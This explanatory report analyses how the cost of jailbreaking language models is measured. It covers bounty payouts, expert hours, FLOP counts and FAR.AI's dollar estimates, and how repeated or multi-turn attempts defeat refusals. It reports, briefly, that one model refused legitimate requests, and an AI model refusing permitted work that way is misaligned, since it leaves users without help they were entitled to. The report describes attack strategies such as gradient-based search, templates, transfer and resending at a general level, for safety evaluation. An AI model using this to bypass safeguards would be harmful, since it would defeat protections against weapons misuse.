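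A bounty can also miss universal jailbreaks that exist, as happened with the two-stage system. Participants found none in 569,000 queries, which suggested that the system was harder to break than the first. By the same calculation, the chance of that result would have been only about 4% if the two systems had been equally weak. Yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

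### What a bounty says about the price of a jailbreak

Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist, proposed in the early 2000s measuring a program's strength by the market price of a new vulnerability in it. By this measure, a program is stronger if a buyer has to offer $50,000 before anyone will find and hand over a flaw than if $500 is enough. The measure is appealing for jailbreaks because it puts different systems on one scale and lets people with relevant skills judge how hard the job is.

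A claimed reward sets an upper limit on the price of a jailbreak, because somebody was willing to do the work for that amount. Anthropic's testers found universal jailbreaks of the first two systems in the 2026 study under programmes that paid at most $35,000, so obtaining one cost no more than that. If a $35,000 offer goes unclaimed for a long time, the price is probably higher.

How much higher, or whether it really is, depends on what the testers were thinking. A tester motivated by money will plan to spend $h$ hours on a search only if

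$$qR > wh,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $q$ is the tester's own estimate of the chance of winning it, and $w$ is the value of an hour of the tester's time. The Times reports that the UK institute's staff below senior level can earn up to about $195,000 a year, or roughly $115 an hour for a 1,700-hour year. At that rate, $35,000 would pay for about 300 hours from someone certain to succeed. It would pay for only about 30 hours from someone who put the odds at one in ten.

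So a tester can sensibly give up long before 300 hours, and an unclaimed reward may mean only that good testers thought their chances were poor. Anthropic's partial payments make the search more attractive than this sum suggests, but they give a tester a reason to stop once a jailbreak answers some of the questions. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge a related problem in the 2025 test. The test paid out as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to develop a more powerful jailbreak.

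The 2025 programme paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. The $92,000 for jailbreak reports comes to about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours, though some participants presumably took part for the challenge or the reputation as much as the money. At the institute's top pay rate, the same hours would have cost over $500,000. The unclaimed $15,000 prize therefore greatly understates the value of the time spent searching.

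A bounty is also not evidence of what a malicious buyer would pay. Someone with a working jailbreak might sell it elsewhere for more, or keep it for private use. The people best placed to find one may not have heard of the programme, or may not have been accepted. Anthropic screened its 2025 applicants partly for ethical judgement, which was sensible but leaves out the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

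Holding the system fixed and raising the reward until someone claimed it would give a better estimate of the price. Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 to as much as $35,000, but it also changed the systems, the questions and the payment rules, so comparing its programmes doesn't reveal the price. Even this method would give the price for only one version of one system. A new attack could quickly lower it, and an update to the classifiers could raise it again.

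### From an expert's hours to an attacker's

The UK institute's figures in hours avoid some of these problems because its staff are paid to keep going. But each comes from one team's work on one model, with no indication of how much the time would vary between teams. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

The team's attacks also change. Davies says his team has responded with more sophisticated ones whenever defenders have made progress. An expert who needs seven hours today may be much more skilled than the one who needed ten minutes six months earlier, in which case the hours understate how much the defences have improved. But testers who have spent two years breaking leading models know which approaches tend to work. An equally clever person without that experience would need time to learn this, and the institute's figures don't include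 that time.

Testers often get help that attackers don't. Anthropic described the design of its safeguards to participants in the 2025 test and told them which of their answers had met the 50% standard, so that they could revise a report and submit it again. An attacker without scientific training might not be able to recognise a good answer. The later programme also let people use the model free of charge. Its testers sent about 114 queries an hour to the production system, and Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from testers whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. A customer who behaved like that on the public service would risk losing the account. The reported hours therefore probably understate what an outsider would need to bypass the safeguards.

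Other features of the tests tend to make the estimate too high. A real attacker can choose which company's model to attack and needs only the answers that matter for one project, while a bounty hunter must use a single method on a fixed list of questions. In the 2025 test, the hardest of the ten questions appeared in only four successful reports and the easiest in more than 30. An attacker who needed answers only to the easier questions would have had a much simpler task than the one Anthropic set.

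These results don't provide a way to convert an expert's hours into a novice's. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but doesn't estimate how much longer, and many novices would presumably give up before finding one. Yet a novice might have broken the first model in the institute's comparison almost as quickly as the expert did, because the attack was already public. For someone without the skill to invent a jailbreak, the time needed depends mostly on whether a working one is available to copy.

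Expert hours also leave out automated work. The Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts attack a chatbot that kept declining a request about a biological weapon. They used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it answered. The automated search that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 is the most extreme example. As programs take over more of the search, each expert hour covers more attempts, so the six hours reported for GPT-5.5 may represent a much larger attack than the seven hours reported for the earlier model.

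## Cost measured in computation and money

When a program does most of the searching for a jailbreak, testers can count the arithmetic operations it performs or estimate what it costs in dollars. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted operations for attacks on small, downloadable models. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated dollar costs for attacks on four commercial hosted models. Neither measure includes the wages of the people who build the attacks.

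### Counting operations

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). A model with $N$ parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, needs about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) to process $L$ tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 trillion FLOPs for 250 tokens. An attack takes the same number of FLOPs on a fast chip as on a slow one, so researchers with different hardware can compare results.

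Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the FLOPs for every attempt on a request. They count the FLOPs used by the target model, any second model that helps write the prompts, and the automated judge that checks whether the attempt worked. One attempt can use far more computation than another. A single step of the gradient-based attack they tested, which requires access to the target's weights, runs the target more than a hundred times.

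For a budget of $\lambda$ attempts, the average computation per trial is

$$\bar C(\lambda) = \sum_{t=1}^{\lambda} c_t\,\bigl[1-\hat R(t-1)\bigr] ,$$

where $c_t$ is the computation that attempt $t$ takes and $\hat R(t-1)$ is the share of trials that succeeded before it (zero for the first attempt). The attacker stops after a success, so early successes keep the average down. A risk-compute curve plots $\hat R(\lambda)$ against this average as the budget grows.

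Suppose each attempt takes 4 teraFLOPs, and that out of 100 requests the model answers 30 on the first attempt and another 30 on the second. With a limit of one attempt per request, the risk is 30% and the average computation is 4 teraFLOPs per request. Raising the limit to two attempts increases the risk to 60% and the average to 6.8 teraFLOPs, since only 70 requests need a second attempt.

To compare curves, Ehghaghi and colleagues use the computation needed to reach 50% risk:

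$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}.$$

In the example, the cost is 6.8 teraFLOPs. If the risk never reaches 50%, the cost is recorded as infinite. This is a censored estimate, because testing stopped after ten attempts and an eleventh might have raised the risk to 50%.

They also calculate average efficiency, which is meant to show how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation and which gives a number even when the risk stays below 50%. It is the area under the curve divided by the largest average cost:

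$$\mathrm{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar C_{\max}}\int \hat R \, d\bar C .$$

As printed, this formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1. But the published values are in risk per teraFLOP, so the researchers must have divided by computation a second time. That makes the efficiency figures harder to interpret than the 50% figures.

### How training changed the cost

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten models from three families, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used the gradient-based method, a second language model that rewrites the prompt after each refusal, and fixed templates. Each attack was limited to ten queries per request. The main results cover 200 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds.

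The developers of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, published a copy after each stage of training, so the researchers could measure how each stage changed the computation needed for a jailbreak. They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The table gives the teraFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk, with the share of requests answered within ten queries in brackets.

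| Model | Gradient-based | Model-guided rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before any refusal training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
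| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The developers then trained it to favour the better of two answers, and later rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Both later stages made the model easier to break. By the end, the template attack needed half as much computation to reach 50% risk as it had after supervised fine-tuning, and it worked on 90% of requests, up from 50%.

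Developers normally release the model from the last stage, so this could matter in practice. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few adversarial examples and that the final stage did little to reinforce refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. The developers of Tulu 3 had also found that safety declined in the later stages, which supports the result for this model. The result comes from only one sequence of training stages, and a company that included refusals in its final stage might see the opposite.

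The extra safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the cost of model-guided rewriting by 43% and of the template attack by 16%. But it made the gradient-based attack much more successful, and the same thing happened on a second set of 100 requests. The researchers point out that the safety training used adversarial prompts written in ordinary language, whereas gradient-based attacks produce strange strings of text. This difference could explain why the training didn't help against these attacks, but not why it made them more successful.

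The benefit of safety training against model-guided rewriting also depended on the attacker's computation budget. With a small budget, an attacker did better against the safety-trained model than against the original. The safety-trained model was harder to attack only at larger budgets. A success rate at ten queries would not show this reversal.

The computation needed also varied with the subject of the request. For the safety-trained model under the template attack, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. On the second set of requests, the largest gap was about threefold. Ehghaghi and colleagues think uneven training data is the likely cause, since some kinds of harm get over three times as many examples as others. They also report that safety training made attacks in some categories more efficient. Their text and a figure caption both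 list cybercrime and other illegal activities among these categories, but the text also lists chemical and biological weapons, while the caption lists misinformation instead.

An attack can require more computation simply because the target model is larger, even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on the largest model as on the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model. Some of it reflects greater resistance, because the share of requests answered within ten queries fell from 99% to 73%.

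The larger model offered little protection against jailbreak templates. The cost rose only 2.8-fold, and the success rate fell from 99% to 94%. Even the 2.8-fold increase is hard to interpret, because the total includes the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes far more computation to run than the smallest target.

The judge also raises doubts about both the computation totals and the count of successful jailbreaks. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that it read about 2,000 tokens per attempt, which by their formula takes about 32 teraFLOPs. Yet for seven of the nine models they attacked directly with templates, they put the total computation needed to reach 50% risk below 30 teraFLOPs, less than a single judgment would take. The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the totals. The judge also sees the rewritten prompt, not the original request, so it can mistake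 a harmless answer for a success. In one of their examples, a request about a piracy site had become a question about open-source software by the tenth attempt, and the judge counted the answer as a jailbreak.

All these attacks were cheap. Running the gradient-based attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one chip, or roughly one to three minutes per request. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, each request costs at most ten cents. Breaking one model may therefore cost several times as much as breaking another and still cost almost nothing.

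None of the ten models was a deployed service with classifiers and account monitoring, so the results don't carry over directly to one. A gradient-based attack requires the model's weights, which an outsider doesn't have for a hosted model. The attacker can instead develop the attack on a small downloadable model and then try it on the hosted one, which avoids most of the cost. When Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this with two open models, the transferred attack worked on 15% of the first set of requests and 6% of the second, and more computation hardly helped.

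Companies tend not to publish how many parameters their leading models have, so an outsider can't calculate how many FLOPs an attack on them takes. An attacker pays the company's listed price per token, and FAR.AI used that price to measure cost.

### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

FAR.AI's toolkit contains 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random and ran them against each model. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

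This random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting any attack that was universal in at least one domain. Total spending on each model averaged about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first one. In their scenario, an attacker tries the candidates in random order, making eight attempts with each and dropping any that succeeds fewer than four times. A surviving candidate then gets a longer test, for a total of 103 attempts, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The researchers chose 103 because a test of that length would accept only 5% of candidates whose true success rate is 75%, but 80% of those whose true rate is 85%.

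In simplified notation, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103-8)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times D .$$

Here $c$ is the average price of an attempt, and $s$ is the share of candidates that survive the first eight attempts. $V$ is the number of candidates in the pool and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries $V/W$ candidates on average. The report calculates $W$ from each candidate's measured success rate, ignoring candidates that worked less than half the time and treating those above 90% as fully reliable. The last factor, $D$, corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful attacks have no techniques in common and grows as they share more.

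Take an invented case in which an attempt costs $0.05 and 5% of candidates survive the first eight attempts. The attacker makes an average of $8 + 0.05 \times 95 = 12.75$ attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 100 passes both tests and the duplicate factor is 2, the cost is

$$\$0.05 \times 12.75 \times 100 \times 2 = \$127.50 .$$

The duplicate factor probably makes the estimates too high for the attacker in the report. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten different weaknesses is easier to break than one with ten versions of a single weakness. But an attacker who draws candidates at random from a fixed pool needs the same number of tries, on average, whether the ten that work are alike or not. In the invented case, this attacker would expect to pay $63.75. Overlap matters for other reasons. The developer may be able to block all ten similar attacks with one fix, and someone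 using a different toolkit may have none of them.

The report's estimates for a first universal jailbreak are as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
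| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The cost depends heavily on the attacker's method. Someone who gave every candidate the full 103 attempts would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The models stayed in the same order at every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

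Oddly, raising one of those settings, the share of requests that a jailbreak must answer, lowers the estimated cost. This is because a stricter standard takes fewer attempts to confirm. By the report's formula, confirming a jailbreak takes 142 attempts if the standard is 60% of requests and 25 if it is 90%. The dollar figures therefore partly measure how much proof the attacker wants that a jailbreak works.

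FAR.AI's two kinds of price can make the same domain look cheap or expensive to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes Grok's weakest domain as reachable for $24, which is the average cost per cyber jailbreak found. But the first cyber jailbreak cost $206, more than the first jailbreak in any of the other three domains where Grok broke. The average may be lower because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, but FAR.AI doesn't give the duplicate factor for each domain.

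The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked across every domain tested, but the report doesn't support this. The $58 is an average cost for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. Most of those from random search worked in only one, and none worked in biology.

Random search found no universal biological jailbreak of any of the four models. The main reason is probably that all four services blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model produced any text. Some jailbreaks may also have gone undetected, because FAR.AI's grader often misses biological ones. The result still suggests that companies with weak safeguards in other areas have put effort into biology.

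### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI calculates the price of an attempt from the tokens used and the company's listed rates, so a company that doubled its rates would double its model's measured cost without improving any safeguard. Differences in spending already affect the comparison between Gemini and Grok. Gemini's average cost per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's, but the search found only 3.5 times as many jailbreaks of Grok. The averages imply that FAR.AI spent about $5,000 on Gemini and $3,650 on Grok, and that difference accounts for the rest of the gap.

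The dollar figures also exclude the cost of building the toolkit. FAR.AI's staff had to collect and adapt the techniques, write software to combine them and prepare hundreds of test requests with checklists for grading the answers. Timm and colleagues accept that, for anyone without their tools, the figures are useful only for comparing how hard models are to break. At the $115 an hour used earlier for the UK institute's staff, half an hour of an expert's time would cost as much as an average Grok jailbreak.

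That half hour might still be worthwhile. One experienced member of FAR.AI's team specified another 500 attacks using the same techniques. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the same experience could expect to find a universal jailbreak of either model within two or three attempts. The expert's attacks tended to exploit the same weak points that random search had found, and none was a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or Sol.

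The formula also leaves out the price of replacing banned accounts, which could matter because the invented case above involves more than a thousand harmful requests even without the duplicate factor.

### The $14,200 bound

When random search finds nothing, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues avoid this with the rule of three, the $3/N$ rule given earlier for failed searches. They set $W$ to 3 for the 1,000 random attacks, which means the attacker tries an average of about 333 candidates to find one that works.

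The rule leads to a simple estimate in money. If a tester spends $S$ dollars on $N$ candidates without success, each candidate has cost $S/N$, and a successful search would take at least $N/3$ candidates on average. The expected cost of a jailbreak is then at least

$$\frac{S}{N} \times \frac{N}{3} = \frac{S}{3}$$

with 95% confidence. A tester who has spent $3,000 in vain can claim a lower bound of $1,000. The bound depends on how much the tester was willing to spend, and two equally strong models will get different bounds if one receives a longer test.

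All 12 combinations of model and domain without a jailbreak have the same bound. This is strange because the companies charge different prices, so bounds based on each model's own costs should differ. The bounds for Fable 5 and Sol also match at every setting in FAR.AI's sensitivity tests. FAR.AI probably used one price per attempt for all the models, but doesn't explain this in the report.

The lower bound on the cost of a biological jailbreak of Grok can't have come from what FAR.AI spent on that model. Its random search of Grok cost about $3,650 across all five domains, and even if all of that had gone to biology, the rule of three would give a bound of only about $1,200. The report treats any cost above $5,000 as a sign of strong safeguards, so Grok's biology rating depends on a figure that the search of Grok doesn't support.

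The bound may also be too high for Fable 5 and Sol. An attacker who drops unpromising candidates after eight attempts should save much of the cost on a model where almost every candidate fails. Such screening cut the typical cost for Gemini from $3,300 to $393, yet the bound for the unbroken models is $14,200 with or without it. The calculation therefore seems to include about 103 attempts on each of the 333 candidates, which implies a price of about $0.41 per attempt. At that price, eight attempts per candidate would cost about $1,100 in total. FAR.AI would need to publish its spending on these two models to settle the question.

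Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. Even if the figure is right, this claim is too strong, because $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost and some attackers will succeed for less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,500. The true average could also be much higher, with no upper limit if the pool contains no working attack.

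FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gets a gap of more than a hundredfold by comparing the $58 average for Grok with the $14,200 bound, but these numbers come from different calculations. Using the estimates for a first jailbreak on both sides, the gap between Grok and the unbroken models is between 69-fold and 139-fold, depending on the domain, and it would be much smaller if the bound is too high. The release also describes the cost as "above $14,200 and rising", but the lower bound rises only if further searches for a jailbreak fail.

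The number of jailbreaks found is better evidence because it doesn't depend on prices. Random search succeeded with 6.3% of attacks on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini. For Fable 5 and Sol, the rule of three puts the share below about 0.3%. Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's pool were at least about 20 times rarer for these two models than for Grok, and at least six times rarer than for Gemini. This comparison covers only attacks fixed in advance.

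FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, but its July estimates already describe older models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the startup Gray Swan tested models including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7, but gives no price for breaking any of them. A newer model isn't necessarily harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 than of its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

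## What happens when a refused request is tried again

Most services that run language models add some randomness to each reply, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. A user can try again in three ways. Resending means submitting the same text in a new conversation, so that only the random choices differ. Rewording means changing the text, which can change the odds of success. Persisting means continuing the same conversation, so the model's input includes its earlier refusal. Resending takes no skill, so if it often worked, the expert hours and searching described so far would overstate what a bypass requires.

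### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts in a row all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, so that $p$ is 0.1%, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Attackers need 1,000 attempts on average, and half get an answer by the 693rd. Anthropic's bounty testers sent its production system about 114 queries an hour. At that rate, 1,000 attempts take about nine hours, though a program could send them much faster.

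To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts to 1%, a developer would need to reduce $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that $p$ was that low would take about 300,000 test attempts with no successes.

The formula also applies when the attacker rewords the request, provided each new version is drawn at random from the same pool of versions. $p$ is then the average success rate across the pool. The formula no longer holds if $p$ changes between attempts, either rising because the attacker learns from the replies or falling because the company starts to treat the account more strictly.

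Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to count a harmless reply as a success. If the 2.3% false-positive rate of FAR.AI's grader applied at random to every reply, about 20% of requests would have a false success within ten attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. One remedy is to check every apparent success again, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did after hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful aims.

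### Why an average success rate misleads

Testers usually publish a success rate averaged over many requests, but very different patterns of success can produce the same average. The table shows four invented cases in which 1% of first attempts succeed. For each case, it gives the share of requests that the model answers at least once as the number of attempts increases.

| How the 1% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
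|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 2% | 1% | 9% | 57% | 95% |
| Half succeed 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If half the requests never succeed and the other half each succeed on 2% of attempts, the average success rate is 1%. With 100 attempts at each request, 87% of the second half succeed at least once, which is 43% of all requests. Applying the formula to the 1% average would give 63%. A thousand attempts bring the total to 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it further.

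If attempts are independent, applying the formula to the average single-attempt success rate gives an upper limit on the success rate after $k$ attempts. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, falls steeply at first as $p$ rises and then levels off, so requests that are harder than average add more failures than the easier ones remove. The single-attempt rate itself is the lower limit.

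These limits can be far apart. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that OpenAI's system card for its older model o1 gave a 6% success rate for single attempts to get harmful text. If each request had been tried ten times, the share answered could have been anywhere from 6% to 46%. Xu and colleagues make a related criticism of the field in general, that a success rate doesn't show whether an attack works consistently from one run to the next.

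### Where power laws come from

Real requests do differ greatly in difficulty, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to repeated sampling. They started from a puzzle in data collected by Hughes and colleagues, who had made many slightly altered attempts at 159 harmful requests on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. For most of the models, the average success rate after $k$ attempts followed a power law:

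$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share still unanswered.

The share of requests still unanswered falls much more slowly under a power law than under the formula for a single request. If every attempt at every request has a 1% chance of success, 37% of requests are still unanswered after 100 attempts and 13% after 200, and each further hundred attempts leaves 37% of the remainder. Under a power law, the attacker has to double the number of attempts to cut the remaining share by the same proportion again.

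Schaeffer and colleagues checked each request separately and found that each did follow the faster, exponential curve. The average is slower because some requests hardly ever succeed. After $k$ attempts, most requests with a success rate well above $1/k$ have been answered, so the remaining requests mostly have rates below $1/k$. The average curve therefore depends on how many very hard requests there are. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$.

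The evenly spread case in the table has $b=1$, so a thousand attempts leave 5% of requests unanswered and ten thousand leave 0.5%. With $b=0.3$, ten times as many attempts would only halve the unanswered share. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was an exception, as its unanswered share fell faster than any power law. This fits the theory, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average.

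This lets testers estimate the spread of single-attempt success rates from a modest sample and then calculate the effect of making many more attempts. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried this method on simulated data, where the true exponent was known, their estimates of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. They estimated that the method reduces computation by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

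The forecast assumes that success rates thin out smoothly towards zero, even among requests that never succeed in the sample. After 10,000 failures, a request that works once in a million attempts looks the same as one that never works. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the true curve flattens below 100%, as it does at 50% in the table, and the forecast will overstate what repeated attempts can achieve.

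Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can remove the slow tail altogether. They work with the probability that a reply is safe, and suppose that across all requests this probability gets as close as we like to some maximum, which they write as $e^{-\mu}$. For large $k$, the share of requests still unanswered is then proportional to

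$$e^{-\mu k}\,k^{-\nu},$$

where $\nu$ describes how rare the safest requests are. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of a harmful reply, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential term soon takes over.

Both patterns, exponential and power-law, appeared in experiments. Without an attack, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was almost perfectly safe on most requests. Under a gradient-based attack, its probability of replying safely was at most about 90% on any request, so 44 attempts would leave under 1% of requests unanswered. A stronger GPT model still followed the slow power law under attack. The Llama result needs some caution because another small model judged the replies. If that judge mistook one safe reply in ten for a harmful one, every request would seem to have a 10% chance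 of success, and the curve would look just as exponential.

### Ten plain repetitions

FAR.AI tested resending directly as a baseline for its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests to each model ten times, without a jailbreak, to imitate a person who keeps asking. They counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies passed all three of their graders. The table compares the results with those of their random search for jailbreaks.

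| Model | Requests answered at least once in ten plain attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 |

The clearest comparison between resending and rewording comes from Gemini, whose refusals held up well against ten identical requests but badly against requests in a different form. In three of the five domains (radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), Google's service blocked none of the requests before the model began to write, so the refusals came later, largely from the model itself. Gemini answered only one of those 216 requests, even though each was sent ten times. But 18 of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain.

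The classifiers on Anthropic's service blocked all 3,600 attempts before Fable produced any text, so Fable's perfect score is not evidence of how well its refusal training works.

Within ten attempts, Grok answered 15 requests from one of FAR.AI's two datasets and none from the other. The 15 included seven of the 36 radiological and nuclear requests, four requests about explosives, three about cyber attacks and one about biology. Timm and colleagues don't report how often each request succeeded. Grok might have answered all 15 every time, in which case repetition added nothing, or only once each.

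Ten attempts are also too few to show much about what a determined attacker could do. For a single request, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. If a model gives no harmful answers in 3,600 attempts pooled across requests, the average success rate on those requests is probably below one in 1,200. But if every request had a success rate of one in 1,200, resending each one a thousand times would still get harmful answers to 57% of them. FAR.AI's baseline shows that someone who gives up after a few tries would get almost nothing from three of these models, but it doesn't show what someone could get by running a program overnight to resend requests.

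Judging by the published blocking rates, more retries may do little against the filters. Each group had 36 requests, and of the 40 rates Timm and colleagues report for blocking before the model writes, 39 are whole multiples of 1/36, as expected if the services blocked each request either every time or never. The exception is GPT-5.6 Sol on radiological and nuclear requests, at 19.9%. This pattern is only suggestive, because it could instead come from how FAR.AI calculated the rates. Timm and colleagues also warn that a service may block a request in one run and let it through in another. If the services do block consistently, most of these blocked requests belong with the ones in the earlier table that never succeed, and resending them is pointless.

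Repeating a request could bypass safeguards more often when combined with an attack. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported on tests of five leading models using its own simple attacks. All five models complied at least once in five attempts with almost every harmful question.

### Attacks over several turns

Companies now test persistence as well as single messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker programs that talk to the model, read its answers and change their approach over several turns. If the attacker is allowed $n$ attacks, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. This is a demanding standard, even for a model that refuses most requests. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, mentioned earlier, is for the cyber prompts in the company's test with fixed prompts. Someone who drew ten of those prompts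 at random would have a 59% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, because $0.915^{10}$ is about 0.41.

The 59% is for the model alone, because OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that surround Astra in its products. The ten answers would also be to different requests, so 59% isn't the chance of eventually getting one particular answer.

OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models in the multi-turn test, and plots the results against the attacker's budget. The company regards this as promising evidence that the training generalises, because the attackers in the test differed considerably from those used in training. On fixed prompts in five categories covering biology, violence and cyber attacks, Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3%, compared with 5.8% to 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are harder to interpret because attacker programs had written the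 prompts specifically to break earlier models, which favours Astra in the comparison. OpenAI did take half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training.

A model can also do well on such tests by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, scored better than earlier models, but OpenAI says some of its higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

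Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn conversations, the model improved on its predecessor, Opus 5, when the topic was biological weapons but got worse when it was surveillance or influence operations. On single messages, it gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. Single-message tests are therefore a poor guide to how a model handles long conversations, or even to whether it has improved at them.

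Other Anthropic system cards suggest two things that may help. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did, which leaves less time for harmless-looking steps to add up to something dangerous. It also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better, in both single messages and longer exchanges, with the safety instructions that Anthropic's website places ahead of the conversation. Customers who used the model through the programming interface without such instructions did not get this improvement.

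Models with downloadable weights seem to do worse. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that multi-turn attacks were highly effective against every such model it tested. The researchers used their own commercial security product for the tests, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses. But the finding is consistent with the attention OpenAI and Anthropic give the problem.

### Why a refusal may not hold

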